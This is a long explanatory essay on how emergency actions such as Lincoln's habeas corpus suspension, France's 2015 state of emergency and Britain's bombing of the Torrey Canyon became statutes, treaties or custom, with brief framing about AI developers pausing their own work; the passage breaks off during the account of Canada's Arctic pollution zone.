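# How Unilateral Emergency Actions Become Binding Rules, from States to AI Developers

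## What it means for an emergency action to become a binding rule

States, international bodies, professions and companies sometimes act in an emergency without clear authority, and their action later becomes a law, a treaty, a contract term or a standing procedure. In September 1766, for example, after a bad harvest and food riots, the British government stopped wheat exports by royal proclamation while Parliament was not sitting. Ministers had no clear power to do this, because the statutes then in force permitted the exports. Parliament met in November and later passed an Indemnity Act, which shielded those responsible for the embargo from legal proceedings. The same sequence now matters in practice for frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current capability, because some have begun to pause or restrict their work on their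 own initiative.

An emergency action is a measure that someone takes under urgent threat, outside or at the edge of the rules that normally apply to them. Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues (2021), in *Emergency Politics After Globalization*, add that the actors present the break with law or convention as temporary and necessary. That justification deserves scrutiny, because authorities can also exploit or construct an emergency. A drastic measure is not an emergency action in this sense if the normal rules already authorize it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, German regional governments restricted basic rights, sometimes by ministerial decree, but they relied on an existing infection-protection act, and courts reviewed the restrictions and occasionally ruled against them.

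Binding authority means either a recognised power to decide for others or a duty that someone other than the actor can enforce. The Indemnity Act of 1766 forgave one embargo but gave ministers no standing power to order another. To grant that power, Parliament would have had to codify the practice, which means writing it down as a rule that specifies who may or must do what, and when.

### From a single action to an enforceable rule

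The path from emergency action to binding rule has five stages, which an imaginary chemical plant can illustrate. The first is a single action, as when a shift supervisor smells gas and shuts the plant down, although company rules reserve that decision for the director. This becomes a repeated practice when other supervisors do the same and their colleagues come to expect it. The company then writes an internal protocol telling any supervisor to shut down above a certain gas reading. That threshold becomes a shared standard when rival companies adopt it through their trade association. Finally, it becomes a binding rule when a regulator writes it into every plant's licence and can fine or close a plant that ignores it.

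| Stage | Who decides | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single action | The person or body on the spot | Nobody beyond the occasion | Nobody; others can only approve or punish the action afterwards |
| Repeated practice | Whoever faces the situation, with earlier cases as a guide | Nobody formally, though others expect the same conduct | Peers, through criticism |
| Written internal protocol | The organisation's leadership | Its own staff | The same leadership, which can also waive or rewrite it |
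| Shared standard | A group of organisations or a professional body | Those that adopt it | The group, through certification, publicity or expulsion |
| Enforceable rule | A legislature, regulator or court, or the parties to a treaty or contract | Everyone within its scope, including those who have changed their minds | An outside body that can order compliance or impose a penalty |

An internal protocol is weaker than its wording suggests, because the people who would have to enforce it are often the people it inconveniences. It may not govern daily conduct at all. Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, discuss an argument by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan that organisations adopt formal structures partly for their symbolic value, and that staff often break the rules and leave decisions unimplemented. Tolbert and Zucker doubt that this can continue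 indefinitely, because a rule should lose its value as a signal of commitment once everyone knows that it has no effect on behaviour. They also found no good evidence on how common such rules were.

A case can stop at any of these stages, or skip some. A legislature may respond to one dramatic action with a statute, before anyone has repeated the action or written a protocol for it. A case can also reverse through containment, or rollback, which is the later restriction or withdrawal of an emergency power. Lawmakers sometimes arrange for this in advance with a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless they renew it. The Roman Republic similarly limited the dictatorship, an emergency office, to a maximum term of six months.

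The opposite outcome is normalisation, also called a ratchet, in which a power first taken as an exception becomes lasting. Heupel and colleagues argue that emergency regimes tend to become normalised, and that much of today's system of global institutions grew out of earlier emergency measures. They acknowledge that their examples come mostly from organisations with unusually strong authority, such as the European Union and the United Nations. Measures that lapsed quietly also leave fewer traces, so the tendency may be weaker than the examples suggest. One of the contributors, Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, argues that the outcome depends on whether the powers appear proportionate to the threat.

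### The routes to bindingness

Ratification after the fact occurs when a competent body approves an action already completed. In private law, a principal can ratify what an agent did without permission, and the law then generally treats the act as authorised from the start. Parliaments do something comparable with indemnity acts and retrospective statutes. Ratification settles the status of the past action, but whether it also authorises the next action of the same kind depends on its wording and on how later officials interpret the precedent.

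Custom operates mainly between states. A practice becomes customary international law, without any signed agreement, when states generally follow it in the belief that the law requires or permits it. One state can begin the process by acting in a way the law does not yet recognize and seeing whether others copy it or protest. A plea of necessity, by contrast, only excuses a breach and leaves the existing rule in place.

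A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, but those states owe its duties to one another and may have to change their domestic law to match. Negotiators can also settle details that custom tends to leave vague, such as whom a state must notify before it acts.

Within a country, a statute applies more widely because it binds people who never agreed to it. The legislature usually names a body to enforce the statute and often authorises an agency to fill in the details by regulation. Courts can strike down a regulation that goes beyond what the legislature authorised.

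Under a funding condition, a government or foundation pays only those who follow a given rule, and the sanction for breaking it is loss of the grant. Anyone who can do without the money can ignore the rule, so this route is strong in fields with one dominant funder and weak where private capital is plentiful.

Contracts can similarly bind a buyer and seller to a rule, and can extend it to people who never dealt with whoever wrote it. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Canadian province of British Columbia decided to grant access to timber only to contractors who could demonstrate acceptable safety standards in their own and their subcontractors' operations. A subcontractor with no agreement with the province would still have to meet the standard or lose the work.

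The last route starts from a voluntary commitment, a published promise that no outside body can enforce directly. Another law may still penalize breaking it. In the United States, for instance, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, so the Commission can take action against a company that publishes a privacy policy and then ignores it. A legislature can go further and require companies to publish a safety policy and comply with it. In either case, the company still writes the promise and may be able to rewrite it, but can no longer break it without risking a penalty.

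### Three kinds of intervention

A unilateral safety intervention is a step that one actor takes on its own initiative to reduce a danger. The actor may restrain its own activity, limit what its customers can do, or act on third parties' property or systems. Each needs a different legal basis because the people affected have consented to different things.

A laboratory that stops its own experiment, or an AI developer that halts the training of a model, seldom needs permission, though delivery contracts, obligations to shareholders, or competition law (if several rivals agree to slow down together) may still get in the way. Making the pause last is harder, because the organization is also free to restart. For the pause to be binding, someone else must have a say in the restart. For example, a regulator might have to approve a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence,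 that a specified activity is acceptably safe.

A company's limits on its customers usually rest on contract. A company that blocks a feature or closes an account relies on terms the customer accepted, while one that turns away a new customer relies on its general freedom to choose its customers. Consumer, competition and anti-discrimination law restrict both powers. A customer who objects can look for another supplier, so one company's limits may only move the dangerous use elsewhere. The company therefore has a reason to want a shared standard or a statute that also covers its rivals.

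Third parties have not agreed in advance to emergency actions that affect them, so pulling down a neighbour's house to stop a fire from spreading, or deleting malicious software from a stranger's computer, would ordinarily be a civil wrong or a crime. To act lawfully, a person needs the owner's consent, a statute, a court order or a recognised defence such as necessity. Good intentions are not enough. Repeating the action does little to make it lawful for a private actor, because each unauthorised entry into someone else's computer is another possible offence. States, however, can help to create customary law through repeated conduct, and that law can later permit the conduct.

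### How a practice takes hold

People follow many rules without any threat of enforcement. Sociologists call the process by which a way of acting becomes established like this institutionalisation. *Society as a Human Product*, part of Berger and Luckmann's book *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), begins with habit. Its example is a man alone on a desert island who tries every morning to build a canoe out of matchsticks. He soon has a fixed series of steps and no longer has to choose among the hundred ways he might do it. An institution arises when a group of people share such patterns and associate particular types of action with particular types of actor. The law, for example, determines who may behead people, as well as when and how.

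Two people who invent a routine together remember why they did so and can drop it. Their children learn it as an established fact, and even the parents begin to think "This is how these things are done." Berger and Luckmann conclude that an institution controls people mainly by existing, and that formal sanctions are supplementary. They also argue that institutions need a shared history and that nobody can create one instantly. An emergency action is by definition a departure from habit, so it is an odd starting point for an institution. On their account, it can only begin to become one when somebody repeats it.

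Tolbert and Zucker applied the theory to organisations and divided the process into habitualisation, objectification and sedimentation. In habitualisation, an organisation devises an arrangement for a particular problem and writes it into its own policies. A few others facing the same problem may do the same, in varying forms and without feeling obliged to. These arrangements are fragile, and some end when the person in the relevant post leaves.

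Objectification is the growth of agreement that the arrangement is worth having. Managers watch what happens to organisations that have adopted it, and the more adopters they see, the less they rely on their own judgement. Often the arrangement also has champions, who have a stake in spreading it and must persuade others that they share a general problem that it solves. Many champions of civil service rules for American local government jobs came from elite families who had lost their traditional hold on local office to political machines dominated by immigrants. Their interest in the rules is a reason to ask who gains when someone proposes to turn an emergency practice into a general standard, though it does not prove that civil service reform was bad.

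With sedimentation, the arrangement spreads to nearly every organisation it is meant for and outlives the people who introduced it. Tolbert and Zucker cite academic tenure and serving drinks on aeroplanes as examples. They expect sedimentation where opposition is weak, advocates keep supporting the arrangement and it visibly produces the results people want. Such results are hard to show for a safety rule meant to prevent a rare disaster, because years without one may mean that the rule works or that the danger was small. Organisations tend to abandon arrangements whose benefits they cannot demonstrate. Reversing a fully established arrangement usually takes a large change in circumstances, as when schools cut back on health officers after vaccines arrived.

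Habitualisation corresponds roughly to the repeated practice and the internal protocol in the chemical plant, and objectification to the shared standard. Sedimentation, though, is different from legal enforceability. Airlines served drinks out of settled custom, and a new statute can be enforceable on the day it takes effect with no habit behind it. Tolbert and Zucker thought their analysis applied best where managers have real discretion, and they suggested testing institutional theory where no powerful actor compels adoption by law or by withholding resources. Their analysis is more useful for explaining how a voluntary practice spreads than for identifying when a government makes it compulsory.

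### Legitimacy

Legitimation is the process by which those affected come to accept an action or power as rightful. It differs from legality, since people may accept an unlawful measure as rightful or reject a lawful one. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished three forms of legitimacy by their basis for acceptance.

Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. Early car makers gained it by entering endurance contests, in which a car that finished gave buyers a practical reason to trust its maker. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that something is right, whether or not the person judging benefits. Deephouse and colleagues observe that many people who happily buy a state lottery ticket would never bet with a bookmaker, even at much better odds. Moral disapproval may explain that choice, which self-interest cannot, although the state's official sanction probably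 matters too. Deephouse and colleagues count regulatory approval as a fourth form of legitimacy. Cognitive legitimacy exists when people find a thing so natural that they do not consider alternatives. The saying that nobody ever lost their job by buying IBM described the 1960s, when buyers had to defend choosing any computer except IBM's.

Customers may tolerate an emergency measure, such as a sudden block on a service, because it protects their own accounts or because they think it right to protect other people. After some years, they may forget that the service ever worked differently.

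Deephouse and colleagues also call an organisation "proper" if someone has recently examined and approved it, and "accepted" if nobody is actively examining it. A food company can be proper to the inspectors who visit it and accepted by shoppers who don't think about it. Acceptance is the more secure position. An organisation under active challenge is "debated", and one that people broadly believe should be radically reformed or cease to exist is "illegitimate". An emergency power is likely to start out as debated. A vote in parliament can make it proper, and a long period without challenge can make it accepted, by which time few people may still be checking whether the original danger persists. A sunset clause interrupts this process by forcing lawmakers to examine the power again on a fixed date.

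## Lincoln in 1861 and France in 2015: approval after the fact

In April 1861 President Abraham Lincoln let the army hold civilians without answering to a judge, and Congress took nearly two years to legislate on this. In November 2015 the French government declared a state of emergency under a 1955 statute, and Parliament later moved several of the emergency powers into ordinary law. Only Lincoln's order was an emergency action in the strict sense, because the French government had legal authority from the first day. The French case is still useful here because the powers outlasted the emergency even though the legislature had provided for emergencies in advance.

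### Lincoln's order and Taney's opinion

A writ of habeas corpus is a court's order to a jailer to bring a prisoner before a judge and justify the detention. The US Constitution allows this protection to be suspended only when public safety requires it during a rebellion or invasion. It does not specify who may order the suspension.

After Virginia seceded in April 1861, the only land routes from the north to Washington ran through Maryland, where a mob had attacked Massachusetts soldiers on their way to the capital. Congress was not sitting, though Lincoln had already summoned it for July 4. His executive order of April 27 authorised General Winfield Scott to suspend the writ of habeas corpus wherever he met resistance along the military lines between Philadelphia and Washington. Scott could also leave the decision to the officer on the spot.

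A month later, soldiers took John Merryman from his house in Maryland and locked him in Fort McHenry on a charge of treason. Chief Justice Roger Taney, acting as a circuit judge, issued a writ of habeas corpus. The fort's commander replied that the president had authorised him to suspend the writ, and asked for time to get instructions. Taney ordered a marshal to seize the commander for contempt, but the garrison would not let the marshal through the gate.

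In *Ex parte Merryman*, Taney held that only Congress could suspend the writ. The suspension clause is in the Constitution's article on Congress, and English monarchs had long before lost the same power to Parliament. Taney thought it implausible that the framers had given a president more power over personal liberty than a king had. He also complained that nobody had announced the suspension to the courts or the public, and that he had learned of it from the commander's letter. He sent his opinion to Lincoln, who ignored it.

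Horace Binney, a Philadelphia lawyer, gave the best-known reply in 1862. Duelholm reconstructs his argument in *Lincoln's Suspension of the Writ of Habeas Corpus*. In England, Binney wrote, Parliament permits a suspension and the executive carries it out. The American Constitution already gives permission, so someone need only judge whether public safety requires a suspension, and Binney thought only the president could do that. The dispute therefore depends on whether that judgement is legislative or executive.

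Lincoln defended his suspension of habeas corpus in his *Message to Congress in Special Session* of July 4. He asked whether "all the laws, but one" should go unexecuted, and the government collapse, to avoid violating that one. But he denied that he had broken any law. He argued that the Constitution's suspension clause was meant for dangerous emergencies, and that a rebellion might prevent Congress from assembling at all. He conceded that enlarging the army and navy without Congress's consent might not have been strictly legal, and said he trusted Congress to ratify those measures.

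### What Congress approved

Congress approved Lincoln's military actions first, in a section added to *An Act to increase the Pay of the Privates* on August 6, 1861. The section covered all his acts and orders since March 4 concerning the army, navy, militia and volunteers, and gave them the same effect as if Congress had authorised them beforehand. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, the Supreme Court later relied on this section in the case of a soldier who claimed a $100 bounty promised under a presidential proclamation.

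Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Civil Liberties During the Civil War* is too broad in describing the August vote as ratifying Lincoln's actions "in all respects". The ratifying section does not mention habeas corpus. An order authorizing a general to suspend it could count as one concerning the army, but Congress had just failed to pass two bills that dealt directly with the suspensions. One bill would have ratified them, but Senator Lyman Trumbull objected that ratifying past orders might imply that Lincoln had no authority to issue new ones, and he proposed a grant of authority instead. Some Republicans apparently opposed any bill because they feared it would look like a rejection of presidential power.

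Meanwhile, in October 1861, Lincoln extended the area covered by the suspension as far as Bangor, Maine. In September 1862 he issued a proclamation suspending the writ for everyone in military custody anywhere in the country. It also imposed martial law on people who discouraged enlistment or resisted the draft.

On March 3, 1863, Congress passed *An Act relating to Habeas Corpus, and regulating Judicial Proceedings*, which said that during the rebellion the president "is authorized to suspend" the writ whenever he judged that public safety required it. Earlier drafts had "shall be", which would have implied that he lacked the power until then. Both members who thought Lincoln had always held the power and those who thought they were granting it could vote for "is". Congress thus left open who held the power under the Constitution and whether the suspensions of the previous two years had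 been lawful.

The wording of the 1863 statute supports the claim that it protected the people who had carried out those earlier suspensions. Hyman, in *Habeas Corpus Act of 1863*, goes further and reads it as legitimising the suspensions themselves. The statute made a presidential order a defence to any lawsuit or prosecution over an arrest made during the rebellion. Defendants could move such cases from state to federal courts, and anyone suing had to do so within two years.

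Congress also required the secretaries of state and war to give the federal courts lists of prisoners, other than prisoners of war, from states where those courts still functioned. If a grand jury then finished its session without indicting a listed prisoner, the judge had to order his release once the prisoner had sworn allegiance and, if the judge required it, given a bond for good behaviour. An officer who disobeyed risked at least six months in jail. These terms restricted the main use of military detention, holding people who had obstructed the war without committing a crime.

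Lincoln signed the Act but worked around it. The secretaries had to supply the lists only as soon as "practicable", and Duelholm concludes that apparently none arrived. That may be an overstatement, since the War Department told the Senate that its rolls were incomplete, which suggests that it had some. Claussen's *Arrest, Arbitrary, During the Civil War* reports that Lincoln kept arresting antiwar protesters after the Act passed. Constituting America's *Ex Parte Vallandigham (1864) And Ex Parte Milligan (1866)* gives 13,000 as the lowest estimate of civilians arrested by the army during the war.

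The conditions did help one prisoner after the fighting had ended. Under the 1863 Act, if the secretaries failed to list a prisoner within twenty days, a petition could secure his release on the same terms. Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana civilian whom a military commission had sentenced to death, petitioned the federal circuit court in Indiana. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, he relied on the Act because no grand jury had indicted him. The circuit judges disagreed with one another and referred the legal questions to the Supreme Court. In 1866, it ruled that the army could not try civilians in loyal states where the ordinary courts were open.

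Congress responded in March 1867 by approving what the Court had just condemned. *An Act to declare valid and conclusive certain Proclamations of the President* legalised presidential orders on martial law, military trials and the arrest of suspected rebels and their supporters, as well as acts done under those orders, from March 1861 to the middle of 1866. It also forbade civil courts to review them. Congress had withheld such sweeping ratification in 1861 and 1863, and the Act contained no conditions to protect the people arrested.

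### France: from twelve days to permanent law

On November 13, 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande's government declared a state of emergency that night. A 1955 statute lets the cabinet do this alone for twelve days, after which only Parliament can extend the emergency. The National Assembly approved a three-month extension by 551 to 6. On July 14, 2016, Hollande announced that he would let the emergency end later that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and within a week Parliament extended the emergency for another six months. It ended on November 1, 2017, after six extensions in all.

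During those two years, prefects, who represent the central government in each département, ordered more than 4,400 searches without a judge's warrant. The interior minister issued around 750 house-arrest orders, and the authorities closed about twenty places of worship. Roughly three quarters of the searches took place in the first three months. Jean-Jacques Urvoas, who led the National Assembly's monitoring of the emergency, concluded in January 2016 that most of its effect had already passed.

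The authorities also used the powers for other purposes. During the UN climate conference in Paris in late 2015, the minister put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest, and the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, let the orders stand. The court claimed to apply its strictest scrutiny to emergency measures, but Johnson's *Permanent Emergency* cites an analysis of the decisions which found that judges used a lower standard for nearly half of the measures. Johnson adds that the measures fell disproportionately on Muslims.

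The law of October 30, 2017 moved modified versions of four powers into the ordinary code on internal security and allowed their use only to prevent terrorism.

| Emergency power | Counterpart from 2017 | Main new limits |
|---|---|---|
| House arrest by the interior minister, with up to twelve hours a day at home and three daily visits to the police | Individual control order by the interior minister | The person may move within at least one municipality; one police visit a day at most; twelve months in total |
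| Search of a home on a prefect's order, by day or night | Home visit and seizure at a prefect's request | A judge must authorise it first, and it cannot normally begin at night |
| Closure of places of worship and other meeting places | Closure of places of worship | Six months at most; what people say or do there must incite violence, hatred or terrorism, or glorify terrorism |
| Security zones with restricted access | Protection perimeter around a place or event at risk | One month at a time, renewable; guards need consent to search a person, but can turn away anyone who refuses |

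Parliament did not carry over the prefects' emergency power to impose curfews. The authorities also used the remaining powers much less. In the law's first year they carried out about a hundred home searches, issued fewer than a hundred control orders and closed a handful of places of worship.

Johnson argues that the emergency ended "in form rather than substance". That goes too far for searches, which a judge must now approve beforehand. It is more accurate for control orders, because although most people under one can keep their jobs, the minister can still restrict their movements for months without charging them with a crime or getting a judge's permission.

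### Why the sunset clause did not end the powers

Parliament set December 31, 2020 as the expiry date for all four powers and required the government to report on their use every year. In December 2020, Parliament moved the expiry date to July 31, 2021, after the government argued that the pandemic had left too little time for a proper debate. A law of July 30, 2021 removed the expiry date and also let prefects close premises attached to a place of worship. The Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, struck out a clause that would have doubled the maximum length of control orders to two years for people who had served long sentences for terrorism.

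The sunset clause made lawmakers reconsider the powers twice, and they kept them both times. But a vote required by a sunset clause may come at a bad time. In October 2020, one attacker murdered the schoolteacher Samuel Paty and another killed three people in a church in Nice. Deputies could expect blame for the next attack if they let the powers lapse, and they risked little by keeping them because the people under control orders were few and unpopular.

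The annual reports did not settle much either, because nobody could count the attacks that the powers had prevented, and supporters could cite low use as proof of restraint and high use as proof of need. The new powers looked mild compared with the 2015 emergency but not compared with the law before it, and after six years fewer people were making the second comparison. Johnson makes the related point that once emergency powers enter ordinary law, it becomes hard to identify the earlier baseline, let alone return to it.

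Expiry dates have had mixed results in other countries. In 1871 the US Congress let President Ulysses Grant suspend habeas corpus against the Ku Klux Klan, but only until the end of its next regular session. Grant used the power in South Carolina, and Congress let it lapse in 1872. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress put an expiry date on sixteen surveillance provisions. It made fourteen of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. In Israel, as Johnson recounts, the Knesset has routinely renewed a state of emergency that dates from 1948. These cases are too few to show how often sunset clauses work, but they suggest that an expiry date matters most when the power still has organised opponents on that date.

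Congress could also have given the 1863 Act a fixed end date, as it did that same day when it authorised the president to license private warships for three years. Instead, it tied the habeas corpus power to the rebellion, and the power ended with the war. The same approach would have been difficult in France because a campaign against terrorism has no recognisable end.

### Breaking the law openly, or authorising in advance

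In a 2003 article, the legal scholar Oren Gross proposed an extra-legal measures model, in which an official who believes that no lawful step can avert a catastrophe may break the law but must disclose what he did and why. The public then judges him through legislatures, juries, courts and elections. It may punish him or ratify the act by a pardon, an indemnity or a statute. The law he broke stays in force throughout. Because he cannot know the verdict in advance, he should hesitate to act unless the need is extreme. Gross worried that lawmakers would otherwise stretch the law to fit the emergency, and that the stretched law would remain afterwards.

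Lincoln's enlargement of the army fits the model well because he acted, admitted he might have broken the law, and asked Congress to decide. His suspension of habeas corpus fits poorly because he did not announce it at the time and denied any breach when he defended it, so Congress never had a confessed violation to judge. The officers whom former prisoners sued bore most of the legal risk. Voters re-elected Lincoln in 1864, but they were judging the whole conduct of the war, so the result is hard to read as a verdict on military arrests.

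Critics object that approval after the fact rewards officials for breaking the law. A frightened public may forgive almost anything, and officials who expect forgiveness have little reason to hold back. The 1867 Act is good evidence for this objection. The objection has less force against the 1863 Act, in which Congress protected officers who had followed orders but required lists of prisoners and the release of those who were not indicted. Without some protection, junior officers would have been liable for the president's decision. But the former prisoners lost their claims, and Congress did not compensate them.

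France's experience supports Gross's fear about stretched law, but it also shows a limit of his remedy. His model suits one dramatic decision by a known official. It is difficult to see how the public could judge 4,400 separate searches, most of which it never heard about. One French ruling came close to approval after the fact. In September 2016 the Constitutional Council found that the rules governing searches in the first week of the emergency had been unconstitutional because they contained no safeguards, but it refused to let defendants use that finding to challenge prosecutions that resulted from those searches.

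The rival view is that a constitution or statute should authorise emergency powers beforehand and limit them. Most countries have done this, at least on paper. In a first draft of *The Determinants of Emergency Constitutions*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2015) found emergency provisions in about 90 per cent of constitutions. Among those, the share requiring a second body to approve an emergency declaration rose from 44 per cent in 1950 to 56 per cent in 2011.

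Limits set in advance worked unevenly in the two cases. The French twelve-day rule brought the question to Parliament at once, which was much better than the two years Congress took, but it did not limit the number of extensions. The limits in the 1863 Act bound Lincoln only weakly during the war, because the courts could not easily act until his ministers had supplied the names of prisoners. The French law of 2017 required a judge's warrant for searches, and this was harder to evade because the police could not begin a search without one.

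In 2004 the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed that each extension of an emergency should need a larger majority than the last. The executive could act alone for a week or two, a simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for about two months, and later renewals would need 60, 70 and finally 80 per cent. Such a rule would not have stopped the first French extension, or the one after Nice, which the National Assembly passed by 489 votes to 26. It might have stopped the extension of May 2016, which passed by little more than two to one with few deputies present, although more would probably have turned up if the rule had required a larger majority.

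## Torrey Canyon and the Arctic: coastal states acting ahead of the law

Legislatures could approve or reject what Lincoln and the French government had done, but no international legislature can do the same for states. When a government acts against a foreign ship at sea without clear authority, its legal position therefore depends largely on how other governments respond. In 1967 Britain bombed the Liberian tanker Torrey Canyon outside British territorial waters, and no state protested. Three years later Canada claimed the power to regulate shipping up to a hundred nautical miles from its Arctic coast, and the United States objected within days. Treaties eventually covered both kinds of action, but Canada had to bargain much harder than Britain for the clause covering its claim.

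### The bombing of the Torrey Canyon

On March 18, 1967, the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground on the Seven Stones, a reef between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly, with a full cargo of crude oil from Kuwait. The tanker was registered in Liberia, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Oil, and chartered to British Petroleum. A salvage team spent more than a week trying to refloat it, and one member died. Meanwhile, naval vessels sprayed detergent on the spreading oil.

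*Oil Pollution the Torrey Canyon*, in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, gives the government's reasons for not bombing the ship at once. The oil lay in sixteen separate tanks beneath a steel deck almost an inch and a half thick, and bombs might have released up to 90,000 more tons without setting it alight. On March 26, while the salvors still hoped for a high tide, gales broke the ship in two, and the next day it was in three pieces.

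On March 28 naval aircraft dropped 42 bombs on the wreck, and air force jets then dropped aviation fuel to feed the fire. High tides put out the flames, so the pilots dropped more bombs and napalm until the ship sank. In all, oil fouled about 120 miles of the Cornish coast and 50 miles of the French coast.

On the high seas, normally only the country whose flag a ship flies has authority over it. Britain's territorial sea reached three nautical miles, and the reef was about seven miles from the Scillies, which put it on the high seas. Lawyers at the time were less sure. The Spectator (1967) called the affair "a jurist's dream" and asked whether the rock was within English jurisdiction. Hansard (1967) records that on April 4 a member of Parliament asked the prime minister what thought the government had given to the legal implications of bombing the ship. The government never offered a legal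 justification. It stressed the extreme danger and said it had decided to bomb only after everything else had failed.

Other governments had little reason to object. France had oil on its own beaches, and neither Liberia nor the owners had much left to protect. Anyone who sued could also expect to recover little, because traditional maritime law limited a shipowner's liability to the value of the ship and cargo, and after the sinking all that remained was one lifeboat worth about $50. British lawyers could not serve a writ on the owners until four months later, when a sister ship stopped at Singapore for provisions. In March, nobody could have counted on the record settlement that the owners eventually paid.

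### The Intervention Convention of 1969

In November 1969 a conference in Brussels adopted a treaty for such cases, whose text appears in PacLII's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* (1969). Its first article settled whether a coastal state may act against a foreign ship on the high seas, by allowing the state to take the measures needed to prevent, reduce or remove a "grave and imminent danger" of oil pollution to its coastline or related interests. The danger must follow from a maritime casualty, such as a collision or a stranding, and the state must have reason to expect major harm. The state cannot use the treaty against a tanker that is merely old or badly run, or against warships.

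Article 2 lists tourist attractions among the interests that a state may protect, along with fisheries, public health and wildlife. A threat to the Cornish holiday trade could therefore help justify bombing a ship.

Britain had made its decision alone. Under Article 3, a coastal state must first consult the other affected states, above all the flag state. It must also notify the owners and anyone else it knows to have an interest, and take their views into account. It may consult independent experts from a list kept by the UN's shipping agency, now the International Maritime Organization (IMO). In cases of "extreme urgency" it may act without notifying or consulting anyone first, but it must still report what it has done. If these rules had applied in 1967, Britain could hardly have claimed extreme urgency for the whole affair, because ten days passed between the stranding and the first bombs.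 The ship's break-up might have qualified, but ministers could have raised the possibility of bombing with Liberia earlier, while the salvors were still at work.

Article 5 requires a state's measures to be proportionate to the actual or threatened damage and to stop once they have achieved their purpose. Proportionality depends on the extent and probability of the damage if the state does nothing, the likelihood that the measures will work, and the damage the measures may cause. British ministers had faced much the same calculation when they feared that bombs would open the tanks without burning the oil.

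The bombing had also left open who should pay if a government went too far, and who should decide whether it had. Under Article 6, a state that breaks the rules must pay for damage caused by measures beyond what was reasonably necessary. If a state destroys a ship within those limits, the owner gets nothing under this treaty. If negotiation fails, Article 8 allows either side to demand conciliation and then arbitration, and the state cannot insist that a shipowner go through the state's courts first. The coastal state therefore makes the first assessment of the danger, but outsiders can review it later.

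The treaty did not settle whether Britain had acted lawfully in 1967. According to the summary in IMO's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, the Convention "affirms" the right to intervene, which suggests that states already had it. The treaty's own text is less definite, and Article 7 preserves whatever other rights states had. Governments could therefore sign whether they approved of the bombing or doubted its legality, much as both camps in Congress could vote for "is authorized" in 1863. The treaty took effect in May 1975 and bound only the states that joined.

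### Custom, silence and necessity

A coastal state acting against a ship from a country outside the treaty still had to rely on general international law, much of which is custom. Customary law requires both a general practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law permits or requires that practice. This belief distinguishes law from courtesy. For example, governments routinely put out a red carpet for visiting presidents, but they don't regard doing so as a legal duty.

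This creates a puzzle about the first state to do something new, which can hardly believe that existing law already allows it. In practice, other states' reactions decide whether its action becomes a rule. In 1945 President Harry Truman claimed for the United States the resources of its continental shelf, the seabed that extends from the coast well beyond the territorial sea. Other coastal states made similar claims instead of protesting, and in 1958 a conference wrote the right to these resources into a treaty.

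A protest is evidence that a practice lacks general acceptance. A state that keeps objecting while a customary rule is forming can also usually stay outside the rule. Silence is harder to interpret. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2018 that a failure to react over time can count as acceptance, provided that states were able to react and the circumstances called for it. Without these conditions, governments would have to monitor every other government's conduct and object to anything they did not accept, or risk losing their rights.

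Silence can also settle a single dispute without creating a rule. A state that accepts a breach after the event, in words or by its conduct, may lose the right to complain about that breach. By staying silent, Liberia may therefore have lost any claim over the *Torrey Canyon*, but its silence is little evidence of whether it thought another such bombing would be lawful.

The bombing is weak evidence of customary law. It was one act by a government that claimed no legal right, and the states that stayed silent had little reason to comment. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention is better evidence. Article 221 preserves a right under "both customary and conventional" law to take proportionate measures beyond the territorial sea after a maritime casualty, so the negotiators evidently regarded some such right as part of custom by then.

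The International Law Commission used the bombing to support a different doctrine, necessity. Article 25 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility allows a state to plead necessity only if all of these conditions hold:

- The act was the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
- It did not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which the obligation was owed, or of the international community.
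- The obligation itself does not rule out a plea of necessity.
- The state did not contribute to the situation.

The "only way" condition is strict. Hansard also records that the prime minister was asked on April 4 why the government had not had the oil pumped into other tankers as soon as the ship was stranded. If pumping would have worked, a plea of necessity would have been hard to sustain, however grave the danger.

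The Commission supplied the necessity argument, which Britain itself had never made. The Commission's reading fits the facts reasonably well, but it was contestable, and in 1990 an arbitral tribunal called its draft article on necessity "controversial". The doctrine gained firmer support in 1997, when the International Court of Justice ruled on a Danube dam project that Hungary had abandoned on environmental grounds. The Court accepted necessity as part of customary law but rejected Hungary's plea, and added that the state invoking necessity is not the sole judge of whether its conditions have been met.

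Necessity would also have been a poor basis for a standing policy, because a state must prove every condition again each time it invokes necessity. The 1969 Convention gave coastal states a right they could rely on when planning, along with corresponding duties.

Canada's action more closely resembles another of the Commission's examples of necessity, from 1893. Hunters were threatening to exterminate a population of fur seals, so Russia banned sealing in an area of the high seas shortly before the hunting season. Its foreign minister called the ban provisional and offered to negotiate a longer-term agreement with Britain, whereas Canada passed a permanent law.

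### Canada's hundred-mile zone

In 1968 prospectors discovered oil at Prudhoe Bay, on the north coast of Alaska. American companies wanted to know whether tankers could carry it through the Northwest Passage, the sea route among Canada's Arctic islands, so they sent the tanker *Manhattan* to try in 1969. Solski (2021) reports in *The Genesis of Article 234 of the UNCLOS* that the ship got through, but icebreakers had to free it many times and the ice punctured its hull. The *Manhattan* made a second trip in 1970.

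At first, Canadians worried more about sovereignty than pollution. Their government had long called these waters Canadian without giving a legal basis for the claim. Its territorial sea was only three miles wide, and the *Manhattan*'s planned route kept to the high seas between the islands. In June 1969 Paul St. Pierre, a member of Parliament, warned of the danger of an oil spill, and by October the government had centred its policy on pollution. Solski observes that environmental control could achieve much of what a claim to sovereignty would, with less controversy.

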